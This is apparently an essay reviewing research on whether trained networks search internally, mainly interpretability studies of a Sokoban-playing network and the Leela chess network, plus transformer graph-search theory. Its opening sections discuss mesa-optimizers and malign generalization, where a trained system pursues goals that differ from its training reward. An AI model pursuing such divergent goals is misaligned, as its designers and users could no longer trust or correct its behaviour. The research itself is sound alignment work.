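A third reply was that the selection stage trains the heuristics. If a person repeatedly compares a few options and learns from the result, the options that come to mind will gradually be the ones that used to win, and past comparisons will shape even decisions that now involve little comparison. In terms of the van, the preference moves from *s* into *p*. The commenter had asked why an objective stored in a neural network's connections should count as less explicit than one written in symbols. Barnett answered that a criterion stored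 in another part of the brain would be "a bit like" an objective function, but wouldn't be explicit, because nobody could easily read it out. Ease of extraction is not a very good answer, for the reason given above. If some signal in the brain assigns values to options and those values decide the choice, people would meet the weaker of the two workable readings, however hard the signal was to decode.

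Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, asked Hubinger what "mesa-optimizer" was supposed to cover. Hubinger replied that a mesa-optimizer is something that mechanistically implements search (LessWrong, *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). He said that humans probably count but are "fairly non-central", and that a bag of heuristics probably doesn't count unless the heuristics guide a planning process.

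Barnett argues that the definition is a poor guide to danger, using humans as an example. If people can be dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, a trained network can be too. The key-collecting network is a smaller example, because it could keep collecting keys after they stopped being useful, even if it had never searched for anything. Barnett would prefer to talk about "malign generalization", meaning that a trained system does something so bad in use that its designers would rather it had failed completely.

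The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed and distinguished three levels of the worry. The most general is that a system might go wrong in any way outside its training conditions. The most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. Shah was mainly concerned with the middle level, where it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal that differs from the one in training. This is a goal in the sense of the intentional stance, so a system can have one with or without an internal search.

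Mikulik, who co-wrote the definition, largely agreed with Shah. He was happy to drop the 2019 paper's claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep another claim that the paper had tied to it, that a system's goals will in general differ from the reward that shaped it. But he didn't think goals were only a matter of interpretation, since neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the part of goals.

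The objection about humans therefore weakens the paper's account of risk more than its definition of search. A good definition of search can exclude walking to work. Excluding Bob's planning would be a problem, but whether the definition does so depends on facts about brains that no one in the discussion claimed to know. Barnett's practical warning holds either way. A researcher who assumes that a network has a clean objective may spend a long time trying to extract one from a system that has only rules for following walls and approaching keys.

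## Does the Sokoban-playing network search?

Researchers have reached three different conclusions about one kind of network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Bush and colleagues concluded that it plans, using something like search. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a separately trained copy and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the inner workings of that second copy and called it a mesa-optimizer. (The last two papers are versions of the Sokoban studies cited earlier for their definition of search and their conflicting headlines.) Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

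### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and 8 by 8 squares of playable space. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. A careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake is obvious.

The network is DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its activations form a stack of grids, called channels, that match the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, so the network has 96 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. One run through the three layers is called a tick, and the network runs three ticks before each move, so a forward pass applies nine layers. The network also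 keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue building an unfinished plan after the player moves.

Unlike TreeQN, DRC(3,3) has no search tree or model of the game built into its architecture. Training rewarded it only for finishing levels and putting boxes on targets, and penalized it slightly for every move.

Its behaviour looks like planning. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that their copy solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. When they gave it six thinking steps, by showing it the opening position six extra times before letting it move, it solved 81.3%. In levels that it solved only with this extra time, it placed its first three boxes later and its last box sooner, as one would expect if the extra time prevented greedy early pushes. Without the extra time, the network often walks the player in a circle at the start of a level, even though every move incurs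 a penalty. Six thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the network played exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the circles seem to give it more time to compute.

So the network does something useful with extra computation. These results don't show that it compares plans, though, because a network that slowly improved a single plan would also benefit from extra computation.

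### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict from which direction the player will next step onto each square of the board, and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. Each probe had just 160 weights and received only the 32 activations that one layer has for that square. Probes that received the raw board did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict its own future moves.

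They also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list, such as "left on the next move, up on the one after". Probes for this did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even with 64 times as many weights. The plan looks like a map with arrows that show the direction in which a box will leave each square, but not when it will leave.

The arrows control what the network does. The researchers drew an arrow by adding the probe's weights for that direction to the activations at a square. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one, marked the short path "never", and drew an arrow at the start of the long path. The network took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for a box, the same method worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Vectors from untrained probes worked about 30% of the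 time for the player and between 4% and 32% of the time for the box. Drawing the right arrow also let the network solve some levels that it otherwise could not solve without extra thinking steps.

This is good evidence that the network has plans that influence its actions. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it comes from watching the arrows change in hand-made levels. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have sealed the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, arrows from two boxes led to the same target until one of them switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows went around it. The arrows also formed routes on boards with no player. Bush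 and colleagues suggest that the network looks for feasible routes between boxes and targets.

The arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often in several places at once, until the pieces met. The paper therefore compares the algorithm to a parallel form of bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal simultaneously.

However, a system can replace a bad route with a better one without comparing the two. A driver who turns around at a closed road may not have had a second route in mind. The probes couldn't have settled whether the network compared routes when a box had two ways out of a square, because a probe returns only one answer per square. If "down" and "right" were both active, the probe would have shown only the stronger one.

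In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked about it, but withheld the paper and disabled web access. On average, the agents recovered 75.8% of 11 findings. They did best at finding what the network represents, but never found that it plans in both directions. This is little evidence about whether the bidirectional reading is true, but it suggests that what the network represents is much easier to find than how it computes those representations.

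### Why the 2024 study found no search

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found much the same map. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, where 100% would mean no false alarms and no misses. They then tried to change the network's next move by editing the directions, using about 24,000 positions from ordinary benchmark levels. The edit produced the intended move 49.3% of the time on average, and it worked for at least one alternative move in 82.5% of positions.

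They accepted that the network has a plan and acts on it, but they found no value attached to each plan, no sign of several plans at once and no mechanism for comparing them, so the network didn't meet their definition of search.

DRC(3,3) has one output that chooses the move and another, called the critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come, which helps with training. To look for values, the researchers trained probes to read the critic's estimate from the activations. Probes that used activations from the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the estimate's variation, while probes that used a single square explained between 41% and 79%, depending on the layer. The single-square readings didn't look like values of different plans. The whole-board probes were probably just counting the squares that the player was going to cross, since every move reduces the reward by the same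 amount.

"Low confidence" was the right label for the finding, because these probes would have missed any number other than the critic's estimate that the network used to choose between routes. The box probe would also have missed a losing route, since it too reported only the strongest direction at each square.

The same study also probed a network with no memory between moves and no repeated ticks. The probe for box directions scored 84.5%, almost as high as on DRC(3,3). The plan formed over the early and middle layers and didn't improve from one move to the next. Being able to read a plan from a network is therefore poor evidence about how the network arrived at it.

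### How the arrows grow

Taufeeque and colleagues stopped relying on probes and read the weights. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. A typical path channel stands for one direction, and a high activation at a square means a box (or the player) will leave the square in that direction. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover ten to fifty moves ahead. The network can therefore store "right" for the first box to cross a square and "down" for a later one.

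To test whether the path channels hold the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased the long-term memory in chosen channels by replacing their activations with those the network would have computed if it had started from scratch one move earlier. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, and the share fell by 41.3%. The number of channels therefore explains only part of the difference. The 10.5% drop still suggests that something outside the path channels matters.

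The arrows grow through small grids of weights, called kernels, that connect each square to its neighbours. A box pushed right moves onto the next square, which then needs its own arrow. One set of kernels extends a route forward, and another extends it backward from a target. Kernels for going straight are stronger than kernels for turning, so the route mostly goes straight until it meets an obstacle. For example, if the straight kernel passes on 0.9 of an activation and the turning kernel 0.4, a right arrow of strength 1 gives the next square a right arrow of 0.9 and a down arrow of 0.4. Walls and targets add negative amounts that cancel the extension. The researchers call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a push leads.

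The kernels also pass back information that a route is blocked. In one large level, a route growing backward from a target reached a fork, continued straight because straight extension is stronger, then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative activation, which spread back along the route towards the fork. The arrows there weakened, and the other branch grew until it joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 other levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses.

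When a box has two open routes, the short-term direction channels compete. At every square, each channel strengthens itself and subtracts from the others. Suppose "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and in each round a direction adds half of its own activation and subtracts half of its rival's. After one round the values are 1.05 and 0.85, after two they are 1.15 and 0.75, and after four they are 1.75 and 0.15. One more round takes "right" below zero. Repeated subtraction widens even a small lead, so it approximates an argmax without any operation that looks up the maximum.

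The researchers tested this on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but within a couple of moves one had suppressed the other. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The 2024 study had looked for this in the same trained network and not found it. The losing route is present in a normal run, represents something the player could do, and is suppressed in favor of another route by a mechanism that researchers can switch off. That makes it stronger evidence of a rejected candidate than "habit" in the rhyming couplet. Four more copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, and most also showed mutual inhibition.

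However, the competition is between directions at one square, and no single activation represents a whole route. The network chooses between two routes at the square where they part, and the extension kernels then spread that choice in both directions. The network also handles each box separately and does not represent whole board positions the way Shannon's chess program did.

The mechanism may explain an odd result from 2024, when Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the network with A*. The network needed more thinking steps on levels with longer solutions, but only slightly more on levels where A* had to expand more positions. The researchers guessed that the network and A* used different heuristics. Parallel growth would have the same effect, because extending ten branches at once takes no longer than extending one, but extending a branch along a longer route takes more steps.

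### Is the winner the best route or the first?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist "in the affirmative". They point to the network's planning process and its path activations, which they compare to a value function. The activations fall when a route hits a dead end, the drop spreads along the route, and the network picks the option with the stronger activations.

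Each option at a fork has a number, and changing that number changes which option wins, so the activations come close to meeting the weaker of the two workable readings of an explicit objective. The number also depends on distant squares, so "down" can lose at one square because of a wall many squares away. Nothing like this happens when a classifier compares "cat" with "dog" in its last layer.

The difficulty is in how Taufeeque and colleagues explain the network's preference for short routes. They say the path activations don't capture length at all, even though training penalised every move. The network usually picks a short route because that route connects first and then suppresses the others. If each end of a route grows by one square per round, a gap of 7 squares closes in four rounds and a gap of 13 takes seven. By the time the longer route could connect, the shorter one has already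 suppressed it.

The researchers checked this by giving the longer route a head start. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They set the starting activations so that both routes were already drawn except for the last two squares. Both routes connected, and the longer one won because it arrived in a straight line, which gave it a higher activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the shorter one won.

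So the preference for short routes is in the part of the network that generates them. Someone who watched the network play would say that it values short routes, but no score for shortness has been found in the path channels. The delivery van example had the same ambiguity, since a dislike of tolls could be in the scores or in the habits that determined which roads were considered.

This undercuts the claim by Taufeeque and colleagues that the learned value function differs harmlessly from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each move. That difference would be a small real example of a mesa-objective that departs from the base objective. But the claim assumes that the activations are a value function. If they mostly record which routes exist and how strongly the kernels have extended them, then training accounted for the move penalty by producing kernels that find short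 routes first, and the penalty isn't missing from the network's objective.

The race is arguably a kind of evaluation. Suppose a firm wants the faster of two roads to a port. It sends a courier down each and adopts the road of whoever arrives first. The firm has compared the travel times without recording either. Giving one courier a head start would bias the comparison, but the firm would still be comparing travel times. On this view, the network measures path length by racing, and the researchers' experiment interfered with the measurement.

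The defence works for the firm because the firm wanted to know the travel times and chose the race to measure them. In the network, finishing first only means that the generator produced that route first. The network's race looks more like opening a padlock by counting up from 000, which always finds the lowest working code without scoring any code for being low. It is generate-and-test, in which the network checks whether a route connects a box to a target and keeps the first one that passes.

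If the race isn't an evaluation, the network can still count as searching in the ordinary sense of the word. Generate-and-test is search, and so is A* without geographic information, which finds the shortest route by reaching nearer towns first. When all roads have the same length, a program can do this with a simple queue and no scores. But without an evaluation, the network has a weaker claim to be an optimizer in the sense of the 2019 paper, which requires an explicit objective and not only a test.

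The race between routes doesn't always decide which one the network takes. In the head-start experiment, both routes connected, and the one with stronger activations won. That strength depended mainly on how straight the route was. This preference may not be arbitrary, because a player has to walk around a box to push it in a new direction, which takes extra moves. Distance also matters somewhat on large boards. In a 40 by 40 level, the activations faded after 10 to 15 squares and the network failed until the researchers multiplied some of its weights by 1.2. An activation that grows with straightness and fades with distance is a crude guide to how many moves a route takes. It could also be a side effect of kernels that training tuned for small boards. The experiments so far don't distinguish between these explanations.

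### The network and the word

The three verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions.

| | Bush and colleagues | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a plan control the moves? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are rival routes for one box active at once? | Their probes couldn't show it | None found | Yes, in a level with two equal routes |
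| What settles the choice? | An evaluation, inferred from revised plans | No mechanism found | Mutual inhibition between directions |
| What do they call it? | Planning that resembles bidirectional search | A plan without explicit search | A mesa-optimizer |

The studies disagree about the network only in the middle rows, where the later work is more convincing. The 2024 study reported no rival routes, while the 2025 study found them, identified the weights that make them compete, and showed what happens without those weights. Bush and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with the 2024 study's, because a network can meet their conditions for planning by repeatedly correcting a single plan.

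The remaining disagreement is largely about definitions. Two people could agree on every weight in DRC(3,3) and still disagree about whether a direction at one square is a candidate or only part of one, and whether one activation can be both the plan and its score. In DENDRAL, a chemist could replace the program that ranked the molecules without changing the molecules, but removing DRC(3,3)'s path activations to install a different evaluator would also remove the routes. The network has not been shown to meet the strictest reading of an explicit objective, which requires a separate part that scores any option.

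Some questions about the network remain open, and one could change this verdict. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The researchers suspect that some of the poorly understood channels act as heuristics on harder levels, by adding activation to some routes and subtracting it from others.

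The level with the sealed corridor suggests what such a heuristic might do. The abandoned route led to a target without running into a wall, but it would have caused a problem for a different box. Neither the race nor the negative activation from walls obviously explains why the arrows moved. A researcher could build a level with two equally long and equally straight routes, one of which traps another box, look for the channel that weakens the bad route, and then patch that channel's signal onto the harmless route. If the network then abandoned the harmless route, it would have a score for consequences that is at least partly separate from the mechanism that draws the arrows.

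## Does a chess network compare alternative lines of play in one forward pass?

In the Sokoban network, researchers found two routes active at once and could switch off the mechanism that eliminated one of them. Such a comparison is harder to find in chess because a line of play includes both players' moves. The most studied chess network also has less time to compare lines, since it chooses each move in one forward pass and keeps no activations for the next move.

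### An engine without its tree search

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and ordinary code uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the policy network, which gives a probability to every legal move, without the tree search. A slightly smaller Leela network using only its policy output has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs.

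The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers. It has one position for each of the 64 squares of the board, as a language model has one for each token, so researchers can examine or change the activations for a single square. The logit for moving a piece from square *s* to square *t* depends only on the final activations, *h*, of those two squares:

logit(*s*, *t*) = *S*(*h*ₛ) · *T*(*h*ₜ),

where *S* and *T* are small networks that are the same for every square. Information about a move therefore has to end up on the squares it involves. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store information about *future* moves in the same way.

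The network learned from games in which an earlier version of Leela used tree search, so training rewarded it for predicting the result of a search in one pass. It could have done this by learning to search, or by learning which moves a search usually selects.

### Looking ahead along one line

In one test position, White can win by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, although no piece moves to h4 until the third move.

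The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning side's moves, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to find that move. Of the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gave at least 50% to each of the winning side's moves and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

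For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example by adding a pawn, on which the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that barely changed the weaker network's output. Then they patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

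One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. When the researchers cut its link from the third move's square to the first move's square, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting this link, a single number, had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after reaching that square.

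A probe given the first move's square identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. It isn't yet evidence of search, because every puzzle has one winning line and the network finds it. A chess player could examine a single tempting sacrifice, play it if it works and otherwise make some safe move. That player looks ahead without comparing lines, and would probably produce the same results in all of these tests. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares lines, which is what they would call search.

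### Two good moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for puzzles in which the network gives substantial probability to two lines, A and B. The network had to give each line's first move a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and follow-up at least 70% each. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching one square would affect only one of these moves. Cruz also excluded checkmates, which the network seems to handle differently. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

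The altered boards had to make both first moves worse. This is sensible, because a board that spoiled only line B might favour line A for reasons unrelated to look-ahead.

Patching the square of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, since the network computes B's logit partly from that square. More interestingly, patching the square of B's *third* move often made the network more likely to start line A. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines of play.

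The effects varied between types of puzzle, and the four types in the detailed results contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one good line. Cruz thinks this is partly because the probability was already divided between two moves.

As in any classifier, however, lowering B's logit raises A's probability even if the network's assessment of A hasn't changed. If A's logit stays at 2.0 while patching B's third move lowers B's logit from 1.8 to 0.8, and all other moves have negligible probability, A's probability rises from 55% to 77%.

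The experiment still adds something important to the 2024 results. If information about B's third move supports B's first move while A is equally likely to win, the network is looking ahead along two lines in the same forward pass. B then has a good claim to be a candidate because, unlike a classifier's label, it is linked to later moves that the network also represents.

How the network scores the candidates is less clear. An evaluator might assess the position each line leads to. Or the network might have learned many tactical patterns, such as "a knight sacrifice here works if a rook can reach that square", each of which adds to the logit of one first move. Patching the rook's square would then disrupt that pattern and help the other line, but only because the final probabilities must add up to 1.

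The behaviour of the head in layer 12 fits this second explanation quite well. In the two-line puzzles, it carried information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, with little exchange between the lines. But one would also expect this separation if the network applied one evaluator to both lines in parallel.

In a few positions that Cruz constructed with two different checkmates, the head did link the third move of one line with the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this may reflect sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. This interpretation seems too generous, because no such puzzle appeared among the 4 million, and the network didn't always find either mate in the constructed positions.

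Cruz found some evidence that the network reuses the same mechanism at different depths. The head also carries information back from the fifth move and, more weakly, from the seventh, and it responds to similar sequences of squares at each depth. But other heads matter more in other kinds of position. Cruz says the experiments can't determine whether the behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

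### When the better line loses

Later work has confirmed the look-ahead results but complicated the idea that the network chooses the line it evaluates most highly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the 2024 tests on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and 8,648 that it "forgets", meaning that the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They found the forgotten puzzles using the logit lens, which applies the network's final move-choosing step to its activations after each layer.

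Look-ahead was also present in the forgotten puzzles, where a probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The researchers also tested forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move was still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the link in layer 12 moved the right move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Two of the four other heads that Cruz identified also showed the expected effect.

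In one of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is a rook sacrifice. The network gave it a probability of 88% after layer 10, but only 12% in the final output, behind two quieter rook moves with 40% and 23%. The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. When the researchers ran the network on the position after each move, the value head gave the sacrifice a 98% chance of winning and the quieter moves a 74% and a 63% chance of *losing*.

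In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the value head scored the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose. So if the policy network had reached both positions internally and scored them as well as its value head does, it would have chosen correctly in nearly all of these puzzles. Leela's tree search makes this comparison by running the network on the position after each move it explores. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and on average 93% of its visits went to the right move.

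This is good evidence against a very capable internal evaluator, but a weaker one could still exist. The value head had a complete forward pass for each new position, while an internal evaluator would have to share 15 layers with everything else the network does. The researchers also selected these puzzles because the network fails on them, so the network may compare lines more successfully in other positions.

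A general preference for safe play seems to lead the network away from the right move. Most forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Changing the activations after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles. The final ranking therefore seems to combine the result of looking ahead with a preference that needn't come from looking ahead. The network could rank a safe move above a sacrifice without working out where the safe move leads.

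### Do rival moves share any machinery?

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a larger Leela network. They broke its computation into features with transcoders and a similar tool for attention, then removed features one at a time to see which affected a move. In the position with the knight sacrifice on g6, they found that features for the rook's attack on h4 contributed to the choice of the knight move, which supports the 2024 account.

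They also compared the network's top two moves across many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each move. On average, only 7% of the features that mattered to either move mattered to both, rising to 8% when the two moves had similar probabilities. Removing a feature affected later features for the same move more than those for the other move.

This is weaker evidence for separate patterns over a shared evaluator than it appears, because Lin and colleagues label each feature by the square on which it is active. If the same feature on two squares counts as two features, a single evaluator working on two squares would look like two separate mechanisms. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights on every square, and the overlap was highest, at 14%, when both moves started from the same square.

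One of their interventions shows how a shared part could work. White could checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which the rook didn't defend. When the researchers copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9%. The signal apparently means "defended" on both squares, so the network can use it to assess moves to different squares. But the feature describes the current board, and a shared evaluator would have to score the position at the end of a line.

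### How to find an evaluator for both lines

Neither of these later studies repeated Cruz's two-line experiment. A better version would record the two logits separately, to show whether a patch only weakens one line or also changes the network's assessment of the other. It would also have to look for the evaluator before the final step. The final step applies the same calculation to every move, so finding a shared calculation there would not be evidence that the network compares lines of play.

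Suppose line A wins a rook and line B wins a knight. Researchers find a component that produces a signal of 5 at the end of A and 3 at the end of B, and the network gives the first moves of A and B logits of 2.5 and 1.5. If the component scores outcomes, copying A's signal to the end of B should raise the logit of B's first move to about 2.5 and leave A's unchanged. The copied signal should have no such predictable effect if each line just triggers its own pattern.

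The researchers could then change the criterion by altering the component so that winning a rook produced a signal of 2. A's logit should fall to about 1.0, and the network should play B. In other positions, the same alteration should weaken lines that win a rook, even with different pieces and squares, but not affect lines that win a knight. A component that passed both tests would be an evaluator that the network applies to each line's outcome.

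## Is scoring all the options at once enough, or must a search proceed in steps?

A chess network could score two lines of play in parallel and pick the better one, or it could use early scores to decide which line to extend. The generate-and-evaluate definition covers both, so a system that scores a fixed set of options and selects the best counts as searching. A stricter definition would also require the scores to determine which candidates the system produces next.

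### The case for each threshold

The padlock example supports the lower threshold. Someone who tries the thousand codes one by one is searching. A thousand people who each try one code on their own copy of the padlock will find the same code in a single attempt, and it would be odd if using more people meant this was no longer a search. The higher threshold also excludes some standard programs. A minimax program without pruning generates every position to a fixed depth, regardless of their scores. The threshold even excludes the person counting up from 000, because a wrong code affects only whether they try another, not which code comes next.

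The main argument for requiring steps is the triviality objection that, without this requirement, any classifier would count as searching, because it scores a fixed set of labels in parallel. Using scores along the way also saves work. Suppose a problem offers ten options at each of six steps, which makes a million complete sequences. A program that keeps only the three best partial sequences after each step scores 10 candidates at the first step and 30 at each of the other five, for a total of 160. It may miss the best sequence, but it can find a good one without producing most of the others.

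One objection is that parallel and serial versions of an algorithm can compute the same function. A programmer can rewrite a classifier's last layer as a loop that scores cat, then dog, then bird, and keeps the best so far. In principle, the programmer could also build an enormous circuit that scores all million sequences at once and returns the same answer as the three-at-a-time program. If only the function mattered, there would be no difference between the two thresholds.

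The definition concerns how a system gets its answer, so this doesn't refute it. But it shows that "in steps" can't just refer to timing. The classifier's loop takes three steps, yet it moves from dog to bird whatever dog's score is. "In steps" should mean that changing an early score can change which candidates appear later, and researchers can test this by intervening. If they raise the score of a partial sequence that the three-at-a-time program would have dropped, the program generates that sequence's continuations, whereas the enormous circuit includes them either way. The Sokoban network, which repeats its layers several times before each move, seems to pass this test, since the signal from a wall weakens one branch and lets another grow.

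### Using layers as steps

A transformer runs each layer once. Later layers can build on the results of earlier ones, but the number of layers limits how many steps this can take. Researchers study this limit with graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. Suppose a graph has one-way edges from S to A and B, from A to C, from B to D, from D to E, and from E to G. To get from S to G, a network has to choose between A and B.

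Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, describe a network that can do this. Its first layer puts the two ends of each edge in one place. Its second layer in effect gives each node a list of the nodes within one step of it, including itself. Each of the next layers merges every node's list with the lists of all the nodes on it.

| Node | After layer 2 (up to 1 step) | After layer 3 (up to 2 steps) | After layer 4 (up to 4 steps) |
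|---|---|---|---|
| S | S, A, B | S, A, B, C, D | S, A, B, C, D, E, G |
| A | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| B | B, D | B, D, E | B, D, E, G |
| D | D, E | D, E, G | D, E, G |
| E | E, G | E, G | E, G |

C and G have no outgoing edges, so their lists never grow. After layer 4, G is on B's list but not on A's, so a fifth layer can choose B.

The lists cover one step, then two, then four, because each merge joins two stretches of path that the network has already found. If information could only move along one edge per layer, S's list would need four rounds to reach G. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) explains the advantage by noting that standard graph neural networks pass messages only along a graph's edges, while attention lets any position in a transformer read from any other.

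Doubling is fast, but according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer of fixed depth can determine whether one node can reach another in graphs of every size. However, the necessary depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The paper's construction handles up to 2^((*d*−20)/2) nodes with *d* layers, so 40 layers can handle 1,024 nodes, and every two extra layers double that number.

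Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can determine which nodes are connected in any graph where connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. That is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The range triples with each layer because the layer multiplies together three copies of the connections found so far. The proof that no such network can do better assumes that none of its attention weights are negative.

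### How far ahead the network looks

Ma and Sojoudi's network performs depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backtracks. Each forward pass outputs one node, which the network reads back as input before choosing the next. It moves to the first unvisited neighbour, in a fixed order, from which the target is close enough. If there is none, it moves to the first unvisited neighbour regardless of distance, and if it has visited every neighbour, it backtracks.

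For any *k* of at least 3, a network with *k* layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(*k*−3)

steps, counting the move to the neighbour. That is 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. Three of the layers do the copying, the first lists and the final choice, and each of the others doubles the range.

In the example, G is four steps from S, so the network needs five layers. The last layer then gives B a score of 6 and A a score of 2, plus a small bonus that breaks ties in alphabetical order. A four-layer network looks only three steps ahead, so A and B both score 2 and the bonus favours A. This network goes to A and C, goes back through A to S, and then tries B, so it reaches G in eight moves instead of four.

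The result assumes that every position can read from every other, including later ones, whereas in most language models a position can read only from earlier ones. It also requires the list of numbers at each position to grow in proportion to the number of nodes. Most importantly, Ma and Sojoudi prove that suitable weights exist by choosing the weights themselves.

The paper proves that a two-layer network can learn depth-first search without the extra look-ahead. In the proof, the first layer is fixed, and training changes only the part of the second layer that determines where it attends. Training uses relabelled copies of one small graph and begins from a carefully chosen starting point. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the network then learns to search any graph with the same number of nodes. The proof does not show that training would find the deeper look-ahead.

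Even the deeper network doesn't meet the higher threshold within one forward pass. If the target were C instead of G, the lists in the table would be the same, because the network doesn't compare them with the target until the last layer. It builds up its information in steps, but it scores the neighbours all at once. Over several passes, its choice of node determines which neighbours it scores next, but that search relies on the network reading back its output.

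### What training finds

Saparov et al. (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that training can produce this kind of list-merging. They trained small transformers to name the next node on a path to a goal, then altered individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer. From these they reconstructed how the networks combined information about different nodes. Merging explained almost all of the examples in the trained networks, while an untrained network showed no such pattern.

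The trained networks didn't double their lists as efficiently as they could have, probably because they had more layers than they needed. One network trained on problems of up to 12 steps could solve problems of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones. Training also became less reliable on larger graphs, and making the networks bigger didn't help.

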